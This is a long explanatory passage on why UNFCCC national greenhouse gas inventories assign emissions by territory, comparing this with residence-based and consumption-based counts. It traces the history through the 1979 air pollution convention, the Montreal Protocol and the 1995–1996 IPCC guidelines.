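# Why UNFCCC national greenhouse gas inventories count emissions by territory

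## What a national emissions inventory counts

A national greenhouse gas inventory is a country's yearly account of the greenhouse gases that human activity releases into the atmosphere and removes from it. Burning coal, making cement and keeping cattle add to the total, while growing forests subtract from it. Governments send their inventories to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the main international climate treaty. The inventories count emissions by territory, so each tonne of gas is assigned to the country where it enters the air, regardless of the emitting firm's nationality or where its customers are.

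Statistical offices use two other rules for other purposes, and the totals differ widely. For the United Kingdom in 2022, the British statistics office (ONS, 2025) gives 405 million tonnes by territory, 500 million by the residence of the emitter and 740 million by what the British consumed.

### The treaty, the panel and the countries that report

Governments adopted the UNFCCC in New York on 9 May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit the following month, as IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* explains. Nearly every state belongs to it. The United States is the only country to have announced that it wants to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 27 February 2026, with effect a year later. People also commonly use "UNFCCC" to mean the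 treaty's secretariat, which publishes the inventories as they arrive.

A separate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), writes the methods for national inventories. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to assess the science of human-made climate change, and it also has a standing task force for inventory guidelines. The IPCC produced the 2006 edition of the guidelines at the UNFCCC's invitation, so that countries would have agreed methods for the figures they report, according to its *Introduction to the 2006 Guidelines* (2006). It added a refinement in 2019. Two more methodology reports should follow in 2027, one on short-lived pollutants that affect the climate and one on removing, capturing and storing carbon dioxide (CO2), according to Enoki (2026), *Update from the IPCC Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas inventories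 (TFI)*.

The treaty calls its members Parties and sorts them into groups with different duties. Annex I of the treaty lists the industrialised countries that belonged to the OECD in 1992, together with Russia, the Baltic states and other former Eastern Bloc economies, according to UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers*. The Annex I Parties took on the earliest and strictest reporting duties, and they file an inventory every year. UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026) lists 43 of them, including the European Union. By August 2026, 42 had filed, and the row for the United States was blank. Most filed in the middle of April, with Norway first on 13 March and Russia last on 25 June.

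Most other Parties are developing countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015, a later treaty under the Convention, requires each of its Parties, developing or not, to provide an inventory and to submit a wider "biennial transparency report" every two years, with the inventory as one part. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, though small island states and the least developed countries may report at their discretion, as UNFCCC's *Biennial Transparency Reports* notes. In July 2026 the agreement's compliance committee found that 105 Parties had met the mandatory reporting requirements and that 14 had still not sent everything, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The second round is due on 31 December 2026.

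Governments use the inventories mainly to set targets and check progress against them. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate plan, called a "nationally determined contribution", and OECD (2024) describes the inventory as the dataset that countries use to define and track these plans. Countries can also use the same figure in domestic law. The UK, for example, measures progress towards net zero emissions by 2050 using its territorial total, which was 371 million tonnes in 2024, 54% below 1990. The secretariat also combines national reports to assess global progress. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) draws on more than 100 first reports, from countries that produced about 75% of global emissions in 2020.

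### How compilers arrive at a number

An inventory is mostly a work of multiplication. Compilers seldom measure gas as it leaves a chimney or an exhaust pipe. They start from a quantity that is easier to observe, and the IPCC's 1996 reference manual gives the basic rule:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure how much of an emitting activity took place in a given period. The IPCC's *Glossary* (2019) offers energy use, metal production, areas of land and the use of lime and fertiliser as examples. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. In round figures chosen for illustration, a country that burns 5 million tonnes of coal, each tonne of which gives off 2.4 tonnes of CO2, has emitted:

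5 million t coal × 2.4 t CO2 per t coal = 12 million t CO2

The manual warns that real calculations are often more complicated, but the principle holds across gases and activities.

The compiler repeats this calculation for every sub-category, such as cars within transport, and adds up the results by sector. The main sectors are energy; industrial processes and product use; agriculture, forestry and other land use; and waste. Methane and nitrous oxide warm the planet more per tonne than CO2, so statisticians use each gas's "global warming potential" to convert its emissions into tonnes of CO2 equivalent. National totals are usually in millions of tonnes, written as Mt CO2e.

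*Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2019 refinement, limits the national total to emissions and removals that result from human activity. Human and natural causes are hard to separate on farmland and in forests, so compilers treat all emissions and removals on managed land as human-made and assume that natural ups and downs average out over the years. To avoid counting the same tonne twice, they count CO2 from burning wood for energy as carbon lost from the land and list it in the energy sector only as a memorandum item outside that sector's total. Each inventory covers a calendar year, and countries are supposed to keep their methods consistent so that a change from one year to the next reflects a change in emissions.

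### Three ways to assign emissions to countries

The formula yields an amount of gas. It does not settle whose amount it is, and for that a further rule is necessary.

The territorial count assigns emissions to the country in whose territory, or offshore area under its jurisdiction, they are released. Goodwin and colleagues set out this rule for national inventories, with special treatment for road fuel and for international ships and aircraft. The UK's territorial figure includes emissions from every business operating in the UK, wherever it is registered, and from foreign visitors' car journeys there. It excludes what British tourists and firms emit abroad.

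A residence-based count assigns emissions to the country where the emitting firm or household is resident. A company is resident, in OECD's wording, where it has "a predominant economic interest". The method comes from the national accounts, the system of economic statistics behind gross domestic product (GDP). It makes emissions and economic figures cover the same firms and people, which economists need when calculating emissions per unit of GDP. Unlike its inventory, the UK's residence-based figure includes the emissions of British tourists in Spain and excludes those of Spanish tourists in Britain. An inventory also puts a supermarket's delivery lorry under road transport, whereas the residence-based accounts put it under wholesale and retail trade, the business that the lorry serves.

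With a consumption-based count, emissions follow the goods. It starts from the territorial figure and corrects for trade:

consumption-based emissions = territorial emissions + emissions caused abroad in making imports − emissions caused at home in making exports

Counting emissions by consumption gives what is often called a carbon footprint. It covers what a country's people consume, wherever it is produced, according to a European Environment Agency (EEA) report. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) cautions that the emissions behind imports are harder to measure than those inside the country's borders. There is a long-running dispute, with its own literature, over whether governments should nevertheless set targets by consumption.

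The British footprint estimate omits land use and forestry, which the territorial estimate includes, so the gap between 405 and 740 Mt CO2e is not purely an effect of trade.

Many writers use "territorial" and "production-based" as synonyms, although the terms have different definitions. A policy brief from T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks attached to the G20, uses "production-based" for emissions within a given territory and acknowledges the difference in a footnote. *From Production-Based to Consumption-Based National Emissions Inventories* (Peters, 2008) calls the UNFCCC's inventories production-based but describes their boundary as territorial. The ONS uses "production" only for the residence-based figure, while the OECD uses it for both territorial and residence-based figures. Readers who see "production-based emissions" in a table therefore have to check which measure it refers to.

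Counting emissions by territory or by residence usually gives the same result for a factory or power station, because the company that runs the plant is resident in the country where it stands. The results can differ for transport. If an airline resident in country A refuels in country B and then flies between two cities in B, the emissions are B's by territory and A's by residence. If the aircraft flies home to A instead, the emissions are still A's by residence but enter no country's total in the inventories, because countries report fuel for international journeys separately. In its guidance on environmental accounts, the United Nations calls the difference "particularly significant for air transport". It can matter as much for shipping. Denmark has a large merchant fleet, and the OECD finds that Danish-owned ships operating abroad explain most of the difference between the country's territorial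 and residence-based figures.

Statisticians can convert a residence-based total into a territorial one. They subtract emissions from fuel that residents buy abroad and from all international flights and voyages by resident operators. They then add emissions from fuel that foreigners buy in the country for road transport and from foreign operators' flights and voyages within the country. The result equals the territorial total if both exclude land use and CO2 from burning biomass.

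### A steel mill under each count

In a hypothetical example, a steel mill in country B emits 10 Mt of CO2 in one year. A firm from country A owns the mill through a local company that runs it, and customers in country C buy all of the steel and use it themselves. The three countries have no other emissions or trade.

The 10 Mt belong to B by territory because the chimney is there. They also belong to B by residence, because the company that runs the mill has its plant, workforce and business there. This makes it a resident of B under the test of predominant economic interest, regardless of who owns its shares. By consumption, B's figure is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 and C's is 0 + 10 − 0 = 10.

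| Count | Country A (owner) | Country B (mill) | Country C (buyer) | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Residence-based | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Consumption-based | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

*Emissions in Mt CO2.*

Country A has a zero in every row because none of the three counts assigns emissions by ownership. A count that did would trace the shares back to the parent firm and assign the 10 Mt to Country A. Residence is easy to confuse with ownership, but the two differ whenever a foreign parent operates through a local company.

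The territorial and residence-based counts differ if a ship whose operator is resident in A first carries the steel between two ports on B's coast, emitting 0.1 Mt. Under the territorial count, B's emissions are then 10.1 Mt. Under the residence-based count, B has 10 Mt and A has 0.1 Mt. The consumption-based count assigns all 10.1 Mt to C, because the steel was made and shipped for use there.

The world total is the same under every rule because each rule assigns every tonne to exactly one country. In the consumption-based count, the emissions in imports and exports cancel when summed over all countries, since every import is another country's export, leaving the sum of territorial emissions. In practice, national inventories add up to somewhat less than the world emits because their totals exclude emissions from fuel used by international ships and aircraft.

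The example also depends on C using the steel itself. If C's factories had built it into cars for a fourth country, the answer could depend on the method. Peters distinguishes two ways of constructing a consumption-based inventory, which treat imported materials differently when they go into further production.

### Why territory

There is no arithmetical reason to prefer one count over another, so the case for counting by territory has to rest on practical or political grounds. Some of these came up in 1996, when the UNFCCC's scientific advisers considered how to divide the emissions of international flights among countries. Their questions, reproduced in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*, included whether a Party could feasibly control the emissions assigned to it and whether the necessary data could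 be precise enough.

National inventories count emissions by territory for three main reasons. First, governments already keep statistics on the fuel their countries produce, trade and use, and compilers can calculate emissions from these. Second, a state's legal authority follows its territory, so a territorial count keeps each government reporting on what lies within its own jurisdiction. Third, the state where a source is located is the one that can license it, tax it or shut it down.

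The same choice arises for AI chips, the processors built to train or run AI models in data centres. A count could assign each chip to the country where it sits, the country of the firm that owns it or the country of the customer who rents it.

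## 1979 to 1992: state sovereignty and the text of the Climate Convention

The UN General Assembly called for a climate treaty in December 1990 (Luomi 2020, *Global Climate Change Governance*), and governments adopted the text in May 1992. They already had two models for assigning pollution to countries. A 1979 air pollution treaty and its sulphur protocol covered gases emitted within a country's borders, while the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer covered chemicals that a country makes or buys.

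### National totals in the air pollution treaties

In the 1960s, scientists linked sulphur emissions in continental Europe to the acidification of Scandinavian lakes. Studies between 1972 and 1977 confirmed that air pollutants could travel several thousand kilometres before they came down, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015). In November 1979, 32 governments and the European Community signed the convention in Geneva.

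The 1979 convention defines the pollution it covers by location. The pollution must have its "physical origin" at least partly within the area under one state's national jurisdiction and do harm in an area under another's. The harm must also occur so far from the origin that it is not generally possible to distinguish the contributions of individual sources. This condition helps explain why countries became the unit of account. Even if nobody can trace the damage in a Norwegian lake to a particular power station, governments can still negotiate over each country's total emissions.

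The duties to share information are geographical too. Under Article 8, countries must share data on emissions from "grid-units of agreed size", which are squares on a map, or on the flow of pollutants across national borders. Article 5 entitles an affected country to consultations with the countries "within which and subject to whose jurisdiction" a significant part of the pollution originates. That wording combines location with legal authority, and a power station is normally under the legal authority of the country where it is located.

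The sulphur protocol, which governments signed in Helsinki in July 1985, made national totals the basis of a binding commitment. Article 2 of the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1985) obliged each Party to reduce its "national annual sulphur emissions or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. A country that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 1980, of which 40,000 drifted abroad, could therefore comply either by cutting its emissions to 70,000 tonnes or by cutting the drift to 28,000 tonnes. If it cut the drift only at plants whose sulphur all crossed the border, its total emissions would still be 88,000 tonnes.

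Each Party had to report its national emissions every year, together with the basis of its calculations. The protocol does not define "national" or prescribe a method for calculating the total, so governments agreed to a percentage cut without writing down which emissions counted as national. They probably saw little need to, since the preamble names fuel combustion and industrial processes as the main sources, and most of these stay in one place, although it also mentions transport, where the sources move.

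The climate negotiators could borrow the national total from this model, but not the physical reason for counting emissions by location. Where sulphur is emitted helps determine whose lakes and forests it damages. CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere and warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, so there is no downwind country and a limit on cross-border drift would have no purpose.

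### Production and consumption in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits both the production and the "consumption" of substances that deplete the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put into refrigerators and insulating foam. It defines consumption with a formula, set out in Article 1 as UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, publishes it:

consumption = production + imports − exports

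Production here means the amount a country makes minus the amount it destroys by approved technologies. For example, a producing country makes 100 tonnes of a CFC and exports 60 to an importing country that has no CFC plant. The importing country puts 10 of those tonnes into refrigerators that it sells to a third country.

| Country | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
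| Producing country | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Importing country | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Buyer of the refrigerators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

*Tonnes of the chemical in bulk.*

The third country's figure is zero because Article 1 excludes any substance inside a manufactured product, unless the product is a container for transporting or storing the substance. The 10 tonnes stay in the importing country's figure, although the gas will escape wherever the refrigerators leak or are scrapped.

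"Consumption" in the Montreal Protocol therefore measures the bulk chemical available to a country's industry in a year. A consumption-based count of greenhouse gases would instead assign the gas in a refrigerator to the buyer's country. A territorial count would include the gas only once it leaked, and would assign it to the country where that happened.

The formula suits a manufactured good partly because of the delay between making the chemical and releasing it. NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency, describes "banks" of ozone-depleting substances in refrigeration equipment, foams and fire extinguishers that leak for years. Counting emissions directly would mean estimating all these leaks, whereas production and trade can be counted from the records of chemical plants and customs offices. The production and trade figure also responds to policy at once, while emissions can continue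 long after the last plant has closed.

Having few producers also helps, because there are fewer plants to audit. Evidence from the related market for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting substances, suggests that the industry is concentrated. According to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, a few transnational chemical companies at first controlled the patents for making HFCs, although other firms later developed their own processes. The Montreal Protocol also allows Parties to transfer production to one another to save costs or to cover shortages when plants close. This rule makes most sense where closing a single plant can leave a country short.

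Limits on both production and consumption give the importing country a duty as well as the producing country. In the example, a limit on production alone would bind only the producing country, which could protect its own users by cutting exports first. The Parties later amended the definition of production to exclude chemicals entirely used up in making other chemicals, and to state that recycled amounts do not count, as UNEP shows in the current text. They did not change the consumption formula.

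Greenhouse gases fit this model badly. CO2 is mostly a waste product that firms don't trade or declare at customs, and it comes from innumerable engines, boilers and furnaces. Methane from cattle doesn't come from a factory at all. Fossil fuel is the nearest equivalent to a CFC, because firms extract it, trade it and keep records of it, and most of its carbon enters the air when someone burns it.

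### Sovereignty and the duty not to cause harm

The legal case for counting emissions by territory starts from Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN Conference on the Human Environment in June 1972, two decades before the UNFCCC. Under this principle, states have the sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies. They also have the responsibility to ensure that activities "within their jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

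Drafters of environmental treaties have repeated the principle ever since. The 1979 air pollution convention quotes it in its preamble as a "common conviction". The preamble in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* also includes it, but says states may exploit their resources under their own "environmental and developmental policies". Adding "developmental" widens the right without changing the duty. The following clause reaffirms the sovereignty of states in international cooperation on climate change. Another clause states that some countries' environmental standards may be inappropriate for other countries, particularly developing ones, and may impose unwarranted costs on them.

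One can argue from this principle for counting emissions by territory. Only the state where a steel mill stands has the sovereign right to decide how the mill operates, and that state also has the duty to prevent the mill from harming others. An inventory should therefore assign the mill's emissions to that state, so that each government reports on the activities it has the right and the duty to control. If the country that bought the steel had to report the emissions instead, its government would answer for a plant that it may not inspect or close. It would also have to rely on the mill's state for data or estimate the emissions without that state's consent.

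The argument is reasonable, but it does not lead to territory alone, because "jurisdiction or control" is wider than territory. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, and states also regulate some of what their citizens and companies do abroad. "Control" can extend to land that a state administers without accepted title. Inventories that applied the phrase literally would include some emissions far outside a state's borders and would sometimes assign the same tonne to two states. For example, a foreign airline's aircraft is subject to the laws of both the country where it lands and the country where it is registered.

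The principle also does not fully exclude the buyer's country. That country has no authority over the foreign mill, but buying steel is an activity within its jurisdiction, and it can tax or restrict what its importers buy. Sovereignty is a good reason for the buyer's government not to regulate the mill. Whether it should report the emissions from producing its imports is a separate question, because estimating those emissions does not reduce the powers of the mill's country.

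The ozone treaties are further evidence that Principle 21 is compatible with more than one way of counting. The preamble of the 1985 Vienna Convention, the parent treaty of the Montreal Protocol, quotes the principle in almost the same words as the 1979 convention, as UNEP's copy shows. The regime under the 1979 convention counted sulphur where it was released, but in 1987 the Vienna Convention's Parties adopted the consumption formula, which counts chemicals by production and trade.

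The principle is also about harm, and an inventory does not determine which states have wronged others. Even the 1979 convention, which dealt with damage that scientists could observe in particular lakes, says in a footnote that it contains no rule on state liability.

### What the Convention prescribes

The UNFCCC's operative articles contain no territorial rule, and the two that set out the inventory duty do not define "national". Article 4.1(a) requires all Parties to develop, update and publish "national inventories" of human-caused emissions by sources and removals by sinks. The inventories must use "comparable methodologies to be agreed upon by the Conference of the Parties", the regular meeting of all the treaty's members. Article 12.1(a) requires each Party to include its inventory in its report to the Conference, "to the extent its capacities permit".

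Both articles exclude gases already controlled by the Montreal Protocol, which the preamble also mentions by name. The negotiators therefore knew of a treaty that limited consumption, but they did not include a comparable formula in the climate treaty. This does not show that they debated the Montreal approach and rejected it.

Article 4.2 commits each Annex I Party to adopt national policies to limit "its" human-caused emissions and to protect and enhance "its" sinks and reservoirs. A sink such as a forest seems to be a country's own only because it is located there. Emissions are less clear, because a government could count an airline's emissions as its own if the airline is resident in the country. Article 4.2(c) again leaves the calculation to methods, which the Conference of the Parties was to agree at its first session and review regularly afterwards.

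The treaty's strongest hint of a territorial count is its definition of emissions. Article 1 defines them as the release of greenhouse gases "into the atmosphere over a specified area and period of time" (United Nations, 1992). This ties emissions to the place of release, which suits a territorial count better than a residence-based one and hardly suits a consumption-based one. The preamble's statement that the largest share of past and current emissions "has originated in developed countries" also suggests a territorial count. But Article 1 does not identify the area, which could be a country's land, its land and offshore waters, or a whole continent.

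The Convention mentions trade as a source of hardship. Article 4.10 calls on the Parties to consider the situation of countries whose economies depend heavily on producing, processing and exporting fossil fuels, or on consuming fossil fuels and energy-intensive products. The negotiators knew climate policy would affect exporters, but they did not move any emissions from the exporter's account to the importer's.

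Article 4.2 also says that Annex I Parties may implement policies jointly with other Parties, so a government can help to reduce emissions outside its own territory. Seven of the 15 countries whose first reports the secretariat reviewed in 1994 discussed this possibility.

These provisions implicitly treat most emissions as belonging to the country where they occur. They do not define the boundary between one country's account and another's. A factory's emissions are easy to assign, but fuel for an international flight, electricity from a neighbour's power station and gas from an offshore platform all need a further rule, which the Convention leaves to the agreed methods. The explicit territorial wording comes from the IPCC's inventory guidelines.

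### Reasons from 1992 and reasons from later

During the negotiations, the arguments about inventories concerned the quality of data. In January 1992 a small group of senior officials from governments and international organisations taking part in the talks met in Bellagio, Italy. The organisers, Chayes, Skolnikoff and Victor (1992), published their own conclusions that March in *A Prompt Start*. They judged information on emissions inadequate, "with the possible exception" of CO2 from burning fossil fuels. Even for that gas, countries had yet to agree on emission factors. Knowledge of how much carbon forests and oceans absorb was "rudimentary", and countries often measured the same thing with different techniques.

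Chayes and colleagues wanted work on common methods to start at once, because it would take a long time and later protocols would need the results. They cited the air pollution treaty as a precedent. They said persuasive evidence that acid rain was killing Western Europe's forests came only after that treaty's Parties agreed on a unified method for measuring sulphur dioxide emissions. They proposed five tasks for the period before the climate treaty took effect, including scientific assessment, common databases and help for developing countries. None of the five was to decide which country should be responsible for emissions from traded goods or foreign-owned plants.

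The academics who organised the meeting wrote the report, and they made clear that the other participants did not necessarily share their views. But it is good evidence of what people close to the talks considered urgent. It supports the claim that measurability mattered at the time, especially for fuel, but not the claim that negotiators weighed the three ways of counting and chose territory on grounds of sovereignty.

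The preamble shows that governments cared about sovereignty in 1992, but the Convention nowhere presents the inventory duty as a consequence of Principle 21. Later writers can fairly use the principle to justify counting emissions by territory, but it remains an inference that the drafters chose the territorial count for that reason. Similarly, Article 4.2 implies that states should report the emissions they can control, because it pairs national policies with a Party's own emissions, but the explicit argument dates from the 1996 discussion of international flights.

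The low stakes may also explain why the Convention left the inventory boundary open. A government that faces no enforceable limit loses little if the boundary of its total is vague. Luomi writes that the absence of legally binding targets and "intentionally ambiguous wording" helped governments to adopt the Convention and bring it into force. Article 4.2, for example, mentions the end of the decade in one subparagraph and 1990 levels in the next, and it expresses the return to those levels as an aim. Luomi is judging the Convention as a whole, decades later, and this does not prove that anyone left the inventory boundary open on purpose.

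The inventory duty looked modest for the same reason. Teaching material from Lewis & Clark Law School calls it "merely" a reporting obligation (quotation marks in the original), then describes it as critical to both the Convention and the Kyoto Protocol, the later treaty with binding targets.

The Convention entered into force on 21 March 1994, according to IIED, and the first national reports were due that September. The interim secretariat reviewed 15 of them, from countries that produced 41% of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels in 1990. In the United Nations' *Compilation and synthesis of national communications from Annex I Parties* (1994), it expressed high confidence in the figures for CO2 from fuel combustion, which agreed with other authoritative sources. It also found that some countries had raised their 1990 figures to allow for unusual weather or imported electricity, and asked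 for guidance on such adjustments. A country that adds emissions from a foreign power station to its own total departs from a purely territorial count, but two years after the Convention's adoption, governments could still do this without clearly breaking any of its articles.

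## 1991 to 1996: the IPCC guidelines and fuel statistics

The IPCC's inventory guidelines set the boundary between national accounts, which the Convention had left undefined. The first edition, from 1995, contains an explicit territorial rule, four exceptions to it and a method for calculating a country's CO2 emissions from its fuel statistics.

### From the Paris meeting to the 1996 revision

Work on the guidelines began before the Convention existed. According to the preface of the IPCC's *Greenhouse Gas Inventory Reporting Instructions* (1995), the need for a standard method was obvious by the Second World Climate Conference in October and November 1990. The OECD and its International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy statistics from governments, oversaw a first compendium of methods, with support from the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway. The compendium covered CO2,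 methane, nitrous oxide and three groups of gases that affect the climate indirectly, but not the substances already under the Montreal Protocol.

Experts, many of them from outside the OECD, discussed the compendium in Paris from 18 to 21 February 1991. At its fifth session, on 13–15 March (IPCC, 1991), the IPCC adopted a slightly modified version as the starting point for its own guidelines. Governments adopted the Convention almost 14 months later.

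The IPCC's scientific working group then developed the guidelines with the OECD and the IEA. National experts commented on drafts, and countries tested the methods by compiling preliminary inventories. Before the IPCC had finished, the committee negotiating the Convention decided that Annex I Parties should provisionally use a draft for their first national reports, as the United Nations' *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1995) records. The IPCC approved the final text in Nairobi in November 1994 and published it in 1995 in three volumes: reporting instructions, a workbook and a reference manual. The Convention's secretariat then drafted a decision for the first Conference of the Parties, under which Annex I Parties should use the guidelines and other countries should do so as far as possible.

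The IPCC issued a revised edition in 1996. A group of more than forty experts reworked the methods for fuel combustion, and other experts added methods for gases that the first edition had left for later. The IPCC's *Introduction to the Reference Manual* (1996) still lists the OECD's report on the Paris meeting first among earlier work.

### What the energy statisticians contributed

Through its part in the first draft, the IEA, which compiles energy statistics, helped decide what an inventory would look like. Its influence was greatest on CO2 from burning fuel. The acknowledgements in the 1995 edition list expert groups on methane from rice, livestock, landfills and coal mines, on nitrous oxide from soils, and on forests and land use. None dealt with CO2 from fossil fuels, probably because the IEA's data and methods already covered most of what a compiler needed.

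Fuel statistics are well suited to estimating CO2 emissions. The CO2 from a tonne of coal depends mainly on its carbon content, whether a power station or a household stove burns it. The methane and nitrous oxide from burning coal also depend on the equipment and how people operate it, so inventory compilers need far more detail to estimate them.

Measurability first appears as a reason in the IPCC's *Greenhouse Gas Inventory Workbook* (1995). People burn fuel in almost every part of an economy. Recording how much of each type goes to each use takes considerable work, and some countries had not done it. The IPCC's solution was to count the carbon in the fuel supplied to the whole economy, because supply is "simple to record" and more countries were likely to have the figures.

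The Carbon Dioxide Information Analysis Center, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was already estimating CO2 emissions for most countries from the United Nations' energy statistics, and every year it recalculated the series back to 1950. In its notes to *CO2 Emissions from Industrial Processes, 1992*, the World Resources Institute called the result the only complete global dataset of CO2 emissions. It said the world total was probably within 10% of actual emissions but warned that the figures for individual countries could be further off. The experts in Paris recommended a more detailed method for the few countries that had the data.

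Other sources of emissions were much harder to measure. In the workbook, the IPCC's technical staff rated international data on fuel consumption as high to medium quality and data on forest change as low. The workbook also reproduces an estimate of the world's carbon budget around 1990, in which fossil fuels and cement released 6.0 billion tonnes of carbon a year, give or take 0.5 billion (about 8%), and deforestation and other changes in land use released 1.6 billion, give or take 1.0 billion (more than 60%).

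The IPCC's passage on measurability explains why a compiler should start from fuel supply instead of fuel use, but not why emissions should belong to the country where they occur. The overview of the 1995 guidelines gives reasons for some exceptions to the territorial rule but none for the rule itself. The choice of fuel supply is linked to the territorial rule because energy statistics are mostly territorial. A ministry records the coal mined in the country and the oil that crosses its border. It does not normally know how much fuel resident companies buy abroad, which a residence-based count requires, or how much foreign fuel went into making imported goods, which a consumption-based count requires. National accountants might have started from resident firms instead if they had written the first draft.

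The IPCC also largely adopted the IEA's definitions of fuels and activities, as it explains in the energy chapter of the revised reference manual, IPCC (1996). This saved governments from collecting the same data under two sets of definitions. The IEA's figures covered about 130 countries, which accounted for about 98% of the world's energy consumption, and the United Nations' figures covered more countries.

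But the IEA had not designed its statistics for inventories, so compilers had to adjust them. For instance, they had to add firewood and crop waste in developing countries and correct for fuel that factories turn into products without burning it. Fuel for international flights was a particular problem because the IEA's "international bunkers" category covered only ships, and the IEA listed aviation fuel under a country's own transport. A compiler who used the tables unaltered would have included international flights in the national total.

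### The territorial rule

Under the 1995 guidelines, a national inventory should cover emissions and removals "within national (including administered) territories and offshore areas over which the country has jurisdiction". The word "administered" extends the inventory to land that a state runs but may not have sovereignty over. An oil platform's emissions belong to the state with jurisdiction over that part of the sea, even if a foreign company owns the platform. Similarly, a power station's emissions belong to the country where it stands, even if a neighbour uses the electricity. Governments disputed this treatment of exported electricity in 1996.

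The IPCC qualified the rule for international transport, road vehicles, wood and products made from fossil fuels. In all four cases, the gas can escape far from where anyone records a quantity. The IPCC generally used the place and time of the recorded event instead of those of the emission, whether that event was selling fuel to a ship, filling a car's tank, felling a tree or turning oil into plastic.

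### Ships and aircraft

Emissions from fuel sold to ships and aircraft for international journeys should "as far as possible" be left out of national totals and reported separately. The 1995 overview gives no reason for this. The revised manual attributes it to guidance from the committee negotiating the Convention, which had decided in favour of separate reporting based on fuel sold and recommended that the Conference of the Parties consider how to allocate the emissions. The Oak Ridge researchers also left these fuels out of national figures. The World Resources Institute says they did so because it was difficult to apportion the fuel among the countries that benefited from the transport.

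A strictly territorial count would also exclude what a ship emits on the high seas, but it would include what the ship emits in port and along the coast. For example, burning 1,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil produces about 3,080 tonnes of CO2 by the workbook's standard values. If a ship takes on that much fuel for an international voyage and burns a twentieth of it before leaving the country's waters, a territorial count would assign about 150 tonnes of the CO2 to that country. The guidelines exclude all of it from the national total, because the fuel supplier's records show how much oil the ship bought but not where the ship burned it.

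### Road fuel

National inventories count emissions from road vehicles in the country where the driver fills the tank. The IPCC's only justification in 1995 was that it expected the resulting error in national emissions to be small. If a lorry driver buys 400 kg of diesel in country A and burns three quarters of it in country B, A's inventory includes all of the roughly 1.3 tonnes of CO2, although the lorry emits almost 1 tonne of it in B. Assigning the emissions exactly would require a record of where each vehicle drives, whereas national statistics already include fuel sales. The errors cancel out if drivers burn as much of B's fuel in A as they burn of A's fuel in B, but they grow if one country's fuel is much cheaper.

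In 1996 the IPCC described this exception differently. It compared its method with CORINAIR, a European inventory system that countries used for reporting under the 1979 air pollution convention. CORINAIR assigned road emissions to the place where vehicles burned the fuel, because scientists needed the locations to model how pollution spreads. The IPCC called this the principle of "territoriality" and its own rule the principle of "political responsibility". The manual does not define "political responsibility", but the phrase presumably refers to the government that can tax or regulate the fuel where it is sold, which is an argument more about control than about data.

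Countries where fuel sales and fuel use differed widely could estimate actual use and report the difference separately, but their national totals still had to follow sales. The IPCC thus acknowledged that its inventories were not strictly territorial for road transport. The resulting error in CO2 figures does not harm the science, but it can affect a country's measured performance.

### Wood

Compilers assume that the carbon in harvested wood enters the air in the country where the tree grew, within a year of felling. The IPCC concluded that the "most workable approach" was to track changes in the amount of living wood in forests and elsewhere. A forest survey can show that wood is gone, but not whether it was burned, made into paper or used to build a house.

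If a country fells trees containing 1 million tonnes of dry wood, half of which is carbon, it reports a release of about 1.8 Mt of CO2, which any regrowth then offsets. If all the wood is exported and used to build houses, this rule records the emission in the wrong country and at the wrong time, because the carbon remains in the houses and any release decades later would occur in the importing country.

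Better estimates were possible, though rough. When the World Resources Institute calculated emissions from tropical deforestation, it subtracted the carbon in logs suitable for sawing or veneer because it assumed the carbon would stay in durable goods. It admitted that some of these logs end up as waste and that other wood products also store carbon. The IPCC allowed countries to account for exports and stored carbon but had no method for doing so yet, and it made developing one a priority for future work.

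### Carbon in products made from fuel

Refineries and chemical plants turn some oil, gas and coal into plastics, lubricants and bitumen for roads. Much of the carbon stays in these products, but some escapes when people use or destroy them. The guidelines assign these emissions to the country that makes the products, even if it exports them. If a plant makes plastic containing 100,000 tonnes of carbon, and a fifth of that carbon escapes when customers abroad burn the plastic as waste, the plant's country reports the resulting CO2, about 73,000 tonnes.

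The IPCC believed the net error was "relatively small" and again promised further work. It gave no figure to support this, and the error would be larger for a country that exports most of its plastic than for one that trades little. The shortcut is convenient, however, because a compiler can find out how much oil a chemical plant receives but would struggle to follow millions of bottles, pipes and toys to their incinerators. It could also lead to double counting, since a country might count emissions from burning old plastic under both fuel and waste.

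### The reference approach, step by step

The reference approach is the IPCC method that estimates a country's CO2 from its supply of fossil fuel. The IPCC divided it into six steps in the 1995 workbook. The first calculates how much of each fuel was available for use in the country during the year:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − international bunkers − stock increase

International bunkers are fuel sold for international voyages and flights. "Consumption" here refers to fuel, not to a consumption-based count of emissions. The formula resembles the Montreal Protocol's for CFCs, with extra deductions for bunkers and fuel that companies put into storage.

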